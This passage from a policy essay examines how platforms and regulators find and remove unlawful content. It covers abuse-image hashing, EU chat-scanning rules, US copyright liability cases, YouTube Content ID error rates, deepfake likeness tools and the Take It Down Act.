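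That choice of harm is consistent with the theory, since each missed image does great harm and a trained reviewer can settle most false alarms without further information. But a published error rate would be stronger evidence than Ofcom's confidence. Another of Ofcom's powers, the technology notice, has a stricter test. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) explains that a notice can require a company to use a specific tool against abuse images or terrorist content, or to develop a new tool against abuse images. Any tool that Ofcom orders a company to use must first be accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. According to Martin, the standards came into force only in September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced any accredited tools.

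A technology notice can also cover private messages, which Ofcom's codes cannot. Ofcom assumed that only 40% of the useful reports from a service come from public content. If matching also covered private messages, the annual benefit for the service with 700,000 users would be about £785,000 instead of £314,000, assuming that reports from private messages protect as many children on average as reports from public content.

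### Private messages and the EU's temporary permission

End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, lets only the sender and recipient read a message. The company carrying the message cannot see its pictures to compute their hashes, so it loses the advantage that hosts have elsewhere in finding copies. Software on the user's phone could still check each picture before encrypting it, which is called client-side scanning. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and shelved it the next year after heavy criticism. Supporters regard client-side scanning as the only way to find abuse images in encrypted chats, while many security researchers say it defeats the purpose of encryption. Martin reports that Ofcom says it has no power to regulate devices, though it did not rule out client-side scanning under a technology notice.

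In the European Union, even scanning unencrypted messages requires special permission. Since December 2020, EU privacy law has protected the confidentiality of webmail and messaging services just as it protects that of telephone calls. A temporary 2021 regulation allowed companies to keep scanning voluntarily for child abuse, but it expired on April 3, 2026, because the Parliament and the member states could not agree on an extension in time. That March, Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that Catherine De Bolle, the head of the EU police agency Europol, had expressed grave concern about how a lapse would affect investigations.

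The gap lasted almost four months. A new regulation, dated July 24, 2026, restored the permission until April 3, 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) notes that encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt. Companies may choose to scan for known images, new images and the grooming of children, but the permission does not cover audio.

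The European Parliament and Council set conditions for companies that use the permission. A company must choose the least intrusive technology available and keep errors as low as possible. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. The company must delete the data within twelve months and give users a way to complain. It must also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology it uses, with the first reports due six months after the regulation takes effect, in early 2027. If companies comply, those reports should provide much better evidence on classifiers than the regulators' current expressions of confidence.

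The regulation acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of every user, including those whose messages contain nothing illegal. The cost of examining an item, s in the earlier formula, is little more than the cost of computing for a public post, but for a private message it also includes whatever people lose when a company inspects their correspondence. If that loss were worth a tenth of a penny per message, scanning ten billion messages would cost £10 million before counting any errors. The IWF believes matching known images preserves privacy. It would presumably put the loss near zero, since software only compares hashes and no person sees an innocent picture. Opponents put the loss much higher, and no experiment can settle which side is right.

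Negotiators are meanwhile working on permanent rules, which the European Commission first proposed in 2022 and which critics call Chat Control. The original proposal would have covered encrypted messages, but the negotiators have provisionally excluded them. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest of official documents and press reports by the anoni.net community, at least nine countries want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and particular users, and to require approval in advance (from a judge, according to one account).

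The Parliament's version would protect innocent users far better, but it would give up most of the advantage of matching, which comes from comparing everybody's files at almost no cost per file. A judge can authorise a search only where there are already grounds for suspicion, and reports from general scanning are one of the main sources of those grounds for the police. The Parliament's version would also exclude new images, just as generative AI is making them more common. However, a representative of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft, cited in the digest, says the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning is inconclusive on whether scanning on this scale is proportionate. The case for restricting known-image matching looks weaker than the case for restricting classifiers in private messages, where more of the flags would be wrong and each one would expose somebody's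 private picture to a moderator.

The negotiators are due to meet next on December 8, 2026. If they don't agree, companies may keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary permission until April 2028.

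## Copyright: from notice and takedown to automatic filters

A few charities can list child abuse images for everybody because every copy is illegal. Nobody could compile such a list of songs, because the same recording may be lawful on the singer's own channel or in a review that plays ten seconds of it, but unlawful in a stranger's upload of the whole album. Most of the identifying falls to the owner, who knows who has a licence. People have argued for almost thirty years about who should do the locating.

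### The owner searches and the host removes

Congress adopted the notice-and-takedown rule in 1998, in section 512 of the US copyright statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared widespread copying, and technology companies, who feared that legal uncertainty would stifle innovation. The copyright owner searches for infringing copies and sends the host a notice, which has to identify the work and the location of the copy. A host that acts on such notices and has a policy of terminating repeat infringers owes no damages for what its users uploaded. It does not have to monitor its service to keep this protection.

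The uploader can object by sending a counter-notice, and the host may then restore the file unless the owner sues. But a host that loses its protection and then loses in court may owe up to $150,000 for each work, while someone who sends a false notice is liable only for knowingly misrepresenting the facts, which is hard to prove. A host in doubt therefore has good reason to remove the file.

Notice and takedown made sense in 1998, when few hosts could recognise a song. Spier and Van Loo argue that automated monitoring has since weakened the economic case for shielding platforms so broadly. But courts have not required platforms to search simply because they can.

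### Tiffany v. eBay

The clearest judicial test of the cheapest-searcher argument was a trademark case, so section 512 did not apply. The jeweller Tiffany sued eBay in 2004 over counterfeit Tiffany silver jewellery that sellers offered on the site. Tiffany bought samples and judged that about three quarters were fake. The trial judge found flaws in the sampling but accepted that a significant portion of the listings were for counterfeits.

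eBay was spending as much as $20 million a year on making the site safer, including more than $5 million on software that looked for suspicious listings. More than 200 of its employees worked only on infringement. Tiffany had budgeted about $763,000 for the problem in 2003, less than 0.05% of its sales. These figures do not show who could search more cheaply, because eBay's money covered every brand and many kinds of fraud, while Tiffany's covered a single brand.

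Tiffany argued that eBay was better placed to police counterfeits. In 2008, Judge Richard Sullivan wrote that the trial had not proved eBay to be the cheaper cost avoider, and that being best situated to stop the infringement would not in itself make eBay legally responsible. The legal question was whether eBay kept serving sellers whom it knew, or had reason to know, were selling fakes. An appeals court agreed in 2010 and held that liability required knowledge of particular listings, not just a general awareness that counterfeits were on the site.

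The two tasks explain why the evidence on cost was inconclusive. eBay could find every listing with "Tiffany" in its title at almost no cost, but it never handled the goods and could not tell from a photograph whether a bracelet was genuine. Tiffany proposed that eBay ban anyone offering five or more Tiffany pieces at once. The judge found that offering that many did not reliably indicate counterfeiting, so the ban would have caught honest dealers too.

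The appeals court also thought that market forces gave eBay a strong incentive to keep counterfeits off its site. That is plausible for jewellery, because the buyers who are angry to discover a fake are eBay's customers. It would be much less plausible for a deepfake of a bystander, who is not a customer of the company involved.

### Cox v. Sony

eBay removed listings when Tiffany reported them. Cox Communications, which sells internet access to about six million subscribers, was accused of ignoring reports. Sony Music and other owners had hired MarkMonitor, a company whose software detects illegal copying and traces it to a subscriber's connection. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, and a subscriber faced termination after thirteen notices. During the period at issue it terminated 32 subscribers for infringement, and hundreds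 of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement that the notices identified.

A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. Seven justices held that a company contributes to its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe, so knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. An owner can prove intent by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use.

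Sony objected that section 512 would be pointless if companies were not liable in the first place. The majority replied that the section creates only a defence, and that failing to qualify for it does not make anyone liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win, but wrote that the majority's rule made the defence obsolete for internet access providers. Under that rule, a provider could sell a connection to a customer who said his last provider had cut him off for piracy, without becoming liable.

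The Cox decision takes the law further from the cheapest-searcher rule than Tiffany did. eBay won partly because it did not know about particular listings, while Cox won even though the copyright owners had already searched and told it which connections to look at. On the facts, though, Cox was a poor candidate for the duty. It stores no copies, so it cannot delete a song and can only cut off a connection. That connection may serve a whole household or a coffee shop, and Cox cannot tell who there did the copying, so the cost of each wrongful removal, w in the formula, would be very high.

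Comparing costs would therefore have supported the same result. But the majority relied on earlier cases about intent, so its rule also seems to protect hosts that could remove a single file in a second. The Congressional Research Service expects it to become harder to hold online platforms, AI companies and shopping sites liable for what their users do. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that defendants will try to extend the ruling to trademarks, which would threaten even the limited duty that Tiffany left in place.

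Hosts still have some reason to comply with section 512, because a company can be liable under the separate doctrine of vicarious liability if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Those conditions fit some video sites better than Cox, which charged the same monthly fee whatever its subscribers did. Congress could also make the section's requirements mandatory, an option the Congressional Research Service raises.

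### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube searches far more than American law requires. It launched its matching system, Content ID, in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. An owner supplies a reference file, such as a recording, and declares which rights it holds in which countries. YouTube compares the fingerprints of new uploads with those of the reference files, on the same principle as matching abuse images. It looks first for the same recording and, if it finds none, for the same melody, which can reveal a cover version. The owner can choose in advance to have YouTube block matching videos, track their audience or collect their advertising revenue.

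Copyright owners choose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims, and by December 2024 YouTube's system had paid them over $12 billion. This makes errors less harmful, because a mistaken claim usually costs the uploader some advertising money but leaves the video up. It also gives both YouTube and the owners an interest in searching. Sexual deepfakes create no such shared interest, because the woman depicted does not want a share of the advertising revenue.

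TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest figures.

| Content ID in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 (0.51% of claims) |
| Disputes resolved in the uploader's favour | about 8.7 million (67.42% of disputes) |
| Claims that the owner could pursue only by suing | 10,698 |
| Lawsuits | fewer than 107 |

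It would be easy to conclude from the second row that about 99.5% of claims are correct, but the figure measures how many people complain. Suppose that a share e of all claims are wrong, and that uploaders dispute a share q of the wrong ones and win. Successful disputes are then eq of all claims. In 2025 they were 0.35%, so

e = 0.35% / q

If uploaders contest every wrong claim, 0.35% of claims are wrong. If they contest one in ten wrong claims, 3.5% of claims are wrong, and if they contest one in fifty, 17% are. YouTube's figures do not show q, the share of wrong claims that uploaders contest.

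There are good reasons to think that q is low. An uploader whose holiday video earns nothing has no financial reason to dispute a record company's claim to its revenue. An uploader who does have money at stake takes a risk by objecting. The copyright owner can reject the dispute and, if the uploader appeals, respond with a formal removal request. If that succeeds, YouTube takes down the video and gives the channel a strike, and enough strikes close the channel. The EFF, an American digital rights group, adds that YouTube is "the only game in town", so unhappy creators cannot put pressure on it by leaving.

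The 67% success rate is also an imperfect measure of how often claims are wrong. Under the rules in YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, a claim expires if the owner does not answer a dispute within 30 days, so some uploaders win because nobody replied, possibly to a valid claim. In a small study that Arnórsson and colleagues cite, 21 of 29 disputes ended this way. People who dispute are also likely to have better cases than people who do not, so the 67% is weak evidence about the other 2.49 billion claims.

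Testing the system directly avoids these problems. For a paper that is still a preliminary draft, Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded music whose copyright status they had established and recorded how Content ID responded. The matching was generally accurate, but the system flagged about 90% of protected works from the three major record companies and only about 50% of those from other labels. Poor fingerprinting is unlikely to explain that gap, because similar technology recognised about 90% of degraded ten-second clips and 99.7% of full tracks in a 2007 study by Google engineers. A more likely reason is that many smaller labels have no reference file in the system, whether because YouTube gave them no access, an intermediary charges too much, or they did not want to join.

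The errors in the other direction came mostly from the information claimants had given YouTube. The researchers uploaded classical works that nobody should have been able to claim, because the compositions were out of copyright and the recordings had open licences that YouTube's rules exclude from Content ID. The system flagged nearly half of the uploads that should have gone through. YouTube does not require claimants to enter a copyright's expiry date, so an outdated claim stays in force until somebody challenges it.

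A system can flag half of the free music it checks and still be right about most of the uploads it flags. Suppose, using invented shares, that 95% of uploads with music contain protected works and the other 5% contain free music. If the system flags 80% of the protected uploads and half of the free ones, about 3% of its flags are wrong.

Only 7,626 copyright owners had access to Content ID in 2025, and the 4,454 who used it were responsible for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Another 295,531 owners asked for removals through a public web form, which works like the notices of section 512. YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID because of the risk of abuse, and it has some evidence. Its reviewers thought that more than 6% of web form requests were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. So the cheapest search is available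 mainly to companies that could have afforded to do their own, while an independent musician has to look for copies by hand or pay an intermediary.

### Article 17 and the ruling in Poland v Parliament

The European Union turned something like YouTube's practice into a legal duty. Under Article 17 of its 2019 copyright directive, a platform that publishes large amounts of users' uploads for profit is liable for unlicensed works unless it meets several conditions. It must make its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works for which owners have supplied the necessary information. After a valid notice, it must also remove the copy and try to prevent future uploads of the work, which is called a staydown duty.

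Smaller newcomers have lighter duties. For its first three years, a service with annual turnover below €10 million must seek licences and act on notices, but must prevent reuploads only if it has more than five million visitors a month.

Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike out the filtering and staydown duties as a violation of freedom of expression. In April 2022, in Poland v Parliament and Council (case C-401/19), the court declined. It accepted that the largest platforms could comply only by using automatic filters, and that filtering before publication restricts expression. It upheld the duties because the directive came with safeguards:

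- A platform may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones.
- Users must be able to rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, parody and similar uses.
- The duty to block begins only when owners supply relevant and necessary information about their works.
- A platform need not block an upload if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know that the upload is unlawful, a limit that follows from the EU's ban on general monitoring.
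- Users must have a quick way to complain, with a person reviewing the decision, and must be able to go to court.

No existing filter can recognise parody reliably, so the first safeguard would forbid nearly all filtering if courts applied it to every upload. The practical reading allows a platform to block only clear cases automatically, such as a whole film, and requires it to let doubtful ones through until somebody complains. Germany wrote this reading into its law, so short extracts, such as fifteen seconds of a song combined with other material, generally stay up there while the platform considers the owner's objection.

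### The case for staydown

Copyright owners have two main complaints about takedown: it never ends, and the host could do the same work far more cheaply. The volume of requests supports the first complaint. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google's search engine received about 250,000 removal requests a year fifteen years ago and more than five billion in 2025. Owners' software produced notices by the million and Google's software processed them, though many concerned pages that Google had never indexed and so could not have appeared in its search results.

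The second complaint rests on economies of scale, since a host that already has a matching system can add another work at little cost. Staydown would also help small owners most, at least in principle, because a wedding photographer can't afford to hire a firm like MarkMonitor to search for copies, as Sony can.

Takedown also produces errors. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied a sample of the 108 million requests that a public archive received over six months in 2013, nearly all of them addressed to Google's search engine. In about one request in 25, the linked material did not match the work the owner had named, which implies some 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Nearly 30% of requests were questionable in some way. The figures are old and concern one search engine, but they show that automated searching by owners also makes mistakes, on a scale that no host could check by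 hand.

### The case against it

The main objection is that a fingerprint can identify the song in a video but not why it is there. A critic who plays a clip to explain its flaws produces the same match as someone who reposts it. This hardly matters for full copies, because few lawful uses need an entire film. But filtering short extracts without considering their context will block criticism and parody along with infringement.

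Staydown also magnifies the effect of a false claim. A mistaken notice under section 512 removes one file, but under staydown it would block every copy until someone got the claim reversed. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes one false takedown. Media Nov Records, a company that posts AI-generated videos to YouTube in bulk and sells a tool that files takedowns automatically, claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed her video, which had 125,000 views, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company withdrew the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, but most people in her position don't have a reporter to help them.

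Filters also miss a lot. Google's *Transparency Report* lists tricks that uploaders use to escape matching, such as mirroring the picture, changing its colours or putting a frame around it. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that the research firm Adalytics found unauthorised clips with a combined 250 million views. They included the new *Lilo & Stitch*, which over 200,000 people had watched on YouTube around the time of its release. Content ID is supposed to serve companies like Disney, so having access to the system does not guarantee that it works.

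Small hosts would find the duty hardest to meet. Google says it spent more than $100 million on Content ID. The EFF argues that a legal duty to filter would secure YouTube's dominance, because no competitor could afford to build such a system or to pay owners as YouTube does. A small host could instead buy matching from a supplier such as Audible Magic for far less. But it would still need reference files from thousands of owners and staff to handle disputes, whereas matching abuse images requires only a few lists.

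The objections are persuasive against blocking extracts automatically and against making every small forum run a filter. They are much weaker against a staydown duty for complete copies on large services, where a match is good evidence of infringement and the host has already paid for the tool. Even there, the duty should come with a real penalty for false claims, and American law hardly provides one.

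### An economic model of filters

That penalty is central to *Efficient copyright filters for online hosting platforms* (De Chiara, Manna and colleagues, 2024), which models a platform deciding how strict a filter to build. A share β of uploads is original, and the rest infringe. A filter of strictness e, between 0 and 1, stops an infringing upload with probability e and wrongly stops an original one with probability γe. Stricter filters cost more. If an infringing upload gets through, the copyright owner finds it with probability η and sends a notice, which costs the platform k to process. Otherwise, the owner suffers a harm H.

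A numerical example shows where the incentives go wrong. A platform receives 1,000 uploads, of which 200 infringe, with e = 0.5, γ = 0.1, η = 0.5, k = $3 and H = $20. Each upload that stays online earns the platform $1 and is worth $2 to users. The filter stops 100 infringing uploads and 40 original ones. The owner would have found half of those 100 infringing uploads anyway.

| Effect of the filter | Platform | Society, including the platform |
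|---|---|---|
| 50 fewer notices to process | +$150 | +$150 |
| 50 infringing uploads that the owner would have missed | −$50 | +$850 |
| 40 original uploads blocked by mistake | −$40 | −$120 |
| Total before paying for the filter | +$60 | +$880 |

A platform that avoids liability by answering notices will build this filter only if it costs less than $60, though society would gain from it at any cost below $880. If the platform had to pay the owner's $1,000 of avoidable harm, the filter would be worth $1,060 to the platform. Because the platform ignores the $180 that users lose, it would then build the filter even at a cost of $1,000, which would leave society worse off. Spier and Van Loo describe the same overreaction.

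De Chiara and colleagues find that making platforms liable may backfire unless copyright owners who send mistaken notices also face a penalty. They propose that an owner pay when a platform challenges a notice and wins in court, and that the penalty rise with the damages the owner could have won. Owners would then check for fair use before sending a notice. Because the remaining notices would be mostly accurate, a regulator could use them to judge a platform's filter. If a platform had to take down too large a share of what it hosts in response to notices, the regulator would consider its filter too weak and the platform would pay a penalty. Large platforms would lose the protection they now get simply by acting on notices.

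The proposal is better balanced than Article 17, which has no comparable penalty for owners, but it conflicts directly with Cox. De Chiara and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator would need a great deal of information, including an independent estimate of the harm an undetected copy causes. The signal also depends on owners who search, so a platform full of pirated work by small artists who never send notices would appear to have an excellent filter.

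### Faces and voices

AI tools have created demand for the same kind of search for imitated faces and voices. YouTube already offers a tool for this, modelled on Content ID. It scans for AI-generated videos that show the face of a person who has opted in, and that person decides what to do about each match. On December 4, 2026, YouTube began extending the tool to singing voices. Diab (2026) explains in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that a participating artist can ask for removal or leave the imitation up.

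Detecting a deepfake of a singer is harder than matching songs, because a new deepfake isn't a copy of an existing file. The software has to recognise the person and judge whether the video is artificial. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that an uploader can object on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest, that AI did not make or alter it, or that the person does not appear in it. Better software could reduce the last two kinds of mistake, but it cannot determine from the video alone whether the person consented.

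Mistakes may also do more harm than they do with music. A likeness claim can block a video and offers no option to share the revenue, although it does not put a strike on the channel. YouTube has not said how long reviews take or how many disputes succeed. The tool protects only people who have enrolled, which is reasonable for a famous singer but leaves out a bystander who does not know that anyone has imitated her.

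In the United States, the NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The right could last up to 70 years after death. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that damages would range from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 per work for online services that do not comply. Besides taking down a reported replica, hosts would have to use digital fingerprints to find further copies of it. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that the bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, after a few senators raised free speech concerns that they expected to resolve before the full Senate voted.

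The fingerprinting duty divides the work sensibly between the person shown and the host. But as with abuse images, matching cannot catch newly generated fakes. It also cannot distinguish a fake posted to deceive people from the same fake in a news report about the deception, so the arguments about context seen in copyright would recur.

The dispute over OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 concerned the stage before any copy exists. Shortly before the launch on September 30, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that film studios and other copyright owners would have to opt out to keep their material out of Sora's videos. Users were soon making clips of well-known cartoon characters. But OpenAI let users put a living person's face into a video only with that person's permission. Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association, said that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing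 infringement. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for faces.

OpenAI had a fair point about identifying, because it could not know every character that somebody owns or which owners would welcome the publicity. An opt-out rule gets that information from the owners, but each owner must find out about every new generator and register with it, and until they do, the generator may use their work. A large studio can manage that for Sora and a dozen competitors, but an illustrator with one popular character probably cannot. OpenAI controls the only place where Sora's videos are made, and can check each request once an owner has told it what to refuse.

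## Intimate images: the US removal law and the UK matching code

Copyright owners in the United States have had a federal removal procedure since 1998. A woman whose intimate pictures appeared online without her consent had no comparable procedure until May 2026, unless she owned the copyright in them. Before then, she had to find the pictures herself and report them under each site's own rules, and a site that ignored her usually broke no law.

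US law requires a platform to remove an intimate image once a victim has reported it. In Britain, Ofcom tells certain services to check everything their users post publicly against a shared list of hashes that victims can add to. Both cover deepfakes as well as real photographs.

### Two forms for the same picture

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that victims may learn of the pictures from a friend, a stranger or a casual search, and that some pay a service to keep scanning for more. Victims then have to work out how to report to each site, and some sites have no contact method. *Mapping the Burden*, a white paper from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls these reporting systems opaque and inconsistent. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people who had been through the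 process and heard similar accounts. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are, but the 2024 study also included an experiment.

The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face recognition and reverse image searches that the faces matched no real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts on X, formerly Twitter. They reported the 25 posts from five accounts as copyright infringement, and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's own policy forbids. In both kinds of report, the sender stated that they did not consent to the picture and wanted it removed immediately, but X required extra legal wording in the copyright reports before it would act on them.

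| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | 13 to 25 hours, 20 on average | none removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but the true removal rate for nudity reports could be above zero. X seemed to handle the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. If it treated the nudity reports the same way, the researchers observed about five decisions, not 25. A true removal rate of 11% would produce no removals about one time in twenty if there were 25 independent decisions, and a rate of 45% would do the same if there were only five. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, also asked for official identification, so a real victim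 who could provide it might have had more success than the invented ones.

The copyright form is of little use to most victims. The photographer owns the copyright, so a woman can use the form for a picture she took of herself but not for one her former boyfriend took. She will rarely own the copyright in a deepfake a stranger made. A copyright notice must also include her full name and street address, which X passes on to whoever posted the picture.

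Even the quick route, a copyright notice, left the victim to find every copy. In a preliminary test, the researchers posted the same picture twice and sent a notice about one copy. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both.

All this happened in 2024, when no federal law required platforms to act on reports of non-consensual nudity. One now does, and the FTC, which enforces it, has sent letters about it to X and other companies. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of sexualised pictures that X's chatbot made, still calls for dedicated reporting pathways. Repeating the audit would show whether X now treats the two kinds of report alike. The repeat would need real volunteers, because the new law protects only identifiable people.

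### How the Take It Down Act works

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. It made publishing non-consensual intimate images a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal procedure. The procedure applies to sites and apps that mainly carry what users post, including social networks, messaging services and games, and to sites that regularly publish such images themselves.

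Removal begins with a request from the person in the picture or somebody she has authorised. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what a valid request must contain: a signature, which can be electronic; enough information for the platform to find the picture; a short statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual; and her contact details. She does not need an account on the platform, and it does not matter who took the photograph.

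The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours and, in that time, make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". In its guidance for businesses, the FTC says people who report a picture do not need to report duplicates. It also advises platforms to give every request a tracking number and to explain any refusal.

For future uploads, the FTC suggests that platforms consider using hash matching to stop a removed picture from reappearing, and sharing the hashes so that other platforms can block it too, but it does not say that the law requires either. The Act therefore falls between notice-and-takedown and notice-and-staydown. The woman with a hundred copies on twenty services has to send twenty requests instead of a hundred, if all the copies are identical and nobody uploads another.

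RAINN, an American organisation that supports survivors of sexual violence, still advises people to report each place where the content appears. Doing so takes more work, but it is prudent while nobody knows how thoroughly platforms will search.

The deadline may also be too late to prevent much of the harm. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, simulated how illegal posts spread. Removing posts within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them, but removing them after delays as long as those five large platforms had reported to an EU database did not. Qiwei and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. A platform could therefore meet the 48-hour deadline every time and still remove most posts after attention to them has peaked. The 48 hours also don't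 begin until the victim has discovered the picture and sent a valid request.

The deadline still has some value, for two reasons. ZwillGen's *Intimate Images*, another law firm's analysis, observes that many major platforms already remove images faster than the deadline requires, so the law mainly affects the slow ones. People also keep reposting intimate images for years, which they don't do with most viral posts, so even a late removal spares the victim some harm.

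### Identical, edited and regenerated copies

Orrick calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear, and "known identical copies" is no clearer. The FTC evidently takes "known" to mean that the platform knows the image, not where each copy is, because it tells platforms that they must find the copies. If the duty covered only copies whose location the platform already knew, the platform would have nothing left to find and could escape the duty by not looking. Tiffany v. eBay gave hosts a similar reason not to look for counterfeits.

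The meaning of "identical" matters more. A strict reading covers only the same file, which a cryptographic hash can find. But copies seldom stay exact. A site usually compresses a picture again when someone reposts it from elsewhere, and a screenshot creates a new file, though nobody looking at the pictures would notice a difference. A looser reading would include any copy that looks the same, which perceptual hashes are designed to find. Orrick recommends that platforms consider perceptual hashing, but its legal advice about reducing risk doesn't settle what the Act requires.

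The British wording is broader. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes a duty, discussed below, to remove a reported picture and anything that is "the same, or substantially the same". The table shows how each wording would probably apply to changes that uploaders make.

| What someone does with the reported picture | "Identical", read strictly | "Identical", read loosely | "Substantially the same" |
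|---|---|---|---|
| Posts the same file again | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Shrinks it or saves it at lower quality | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Crops it heavily or mirrors it | Not covered | Doubtful | Probably covered, though a hash may not find it |
| Has a generator make a new picture of the same woman | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |

As an invented example, suppose that 40 of the hundred copies are exact, 35 are resized or compressed, 15 are heavily edited and 10 are new pictures from the same generator. After the woman's twenty requests, platforms would remove 40 pictures under the strict reading and 75 under the loose one. Both searches take about the same amount of computing. The looser search brings a few false matches, but a moderator can compare each one with the reported picture in seconds. The strict reading seems to give platforms no benefit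 that would justify leaving 35 more copies online.

Neither reading helps with the ten new pictures. The victim has to find each one herself and then send a new request. A platform would need software that recognises her face to find them for her, like the tool YouTube offers to people who enrol. Few victims would want to enrol their faces on every platform, and a platform that searched for faces without enrolment would have to analyse everybody's face.

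### Penalties and enforcement so far

A platform that breaks the removal rules faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Ignoring 25 requests from real women, as X ignored the 25 in the audit, could cost $1.3 million if each ignored request counts as a violation. If handling a request properly costs $20, a platform considering only money would comply as long as it expected to pay the full penalty for at least one in every 2,654 requests it ignored. The penalty is therefore large enough to make compliance worthwhile for any company that the FTC can reach, provided that the FTC sometimes collects it.

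Before the deadline, the FTC sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X. In May 2026, as enforcement began, it opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that have no removal procedure or do not act on valid requests. The next day, it sent warning letters to a dozen companies it did not name. In the letter it published, the FTC said its staff had found potential violations, including the lack of any way to request removal, and gave the recipient 48 hours to get in touch. The letter is not a formal finding. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against a platform since then, although federal prosecutors in New York have announced the arrest of two people under the Act's criminal provisions.

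The companies that got letters were easy to catch because anyone can see that a website has no removal form. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a platform with a form has made a reasonable search for copies. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to complain if a platform has not removed a picture or responded after 48 hours. But a victim would have to find missed copies before she could complain about them, which means doing the search that the law was supposed to spare her. The FTC could instead run its own tests, as the researchers did on X.

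Some uploaders will move to sites the FTC can't reach. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that the sharing of sexual deepfakes on three forums rose after Congress passed the bill and a major deepfake site closed. The study came out before platforms had to remove anything, so it is not evidence about the removal procedure, but it suggests that the threat of prosecution was not enough to make people stop.

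### False requests, appeals and encryption

The EFF and other critics of the Act warned that people would use it to remove lawful material. Requesters do not have to prove that they are the person pictured or that they did not consent. A man with a grudge against an adult performer could claim to represent her and have her videos taken down. A politician could try the same with an embarrassing photograph that a newspaper had lawfully published. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and shields platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a platform that is unsure about a request will remove the material.

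How much this matters depends on how many requests are false. If a platform removes every reported picture without investigating, each true request prevents harm h and each false one causes a loss w, in the terms of the earlier formula. Removal does more good than harm as long as the share of false requests is below

h / (h + w)

With the earlier invented values of $1,000 for h and $50 for w, that limit is 95%. If a performer relies on the video for income and losing it costs her $5,000, the limit falls to 17%. Nobody has published the share of false requests under the Act. YouTube estimated that about 6% of requests through its copyright web form were false, which would be below either limit. False requests may be more common under the Act, though, because people who want to silence someone may find a nude picture a more tempting pretext than a song.

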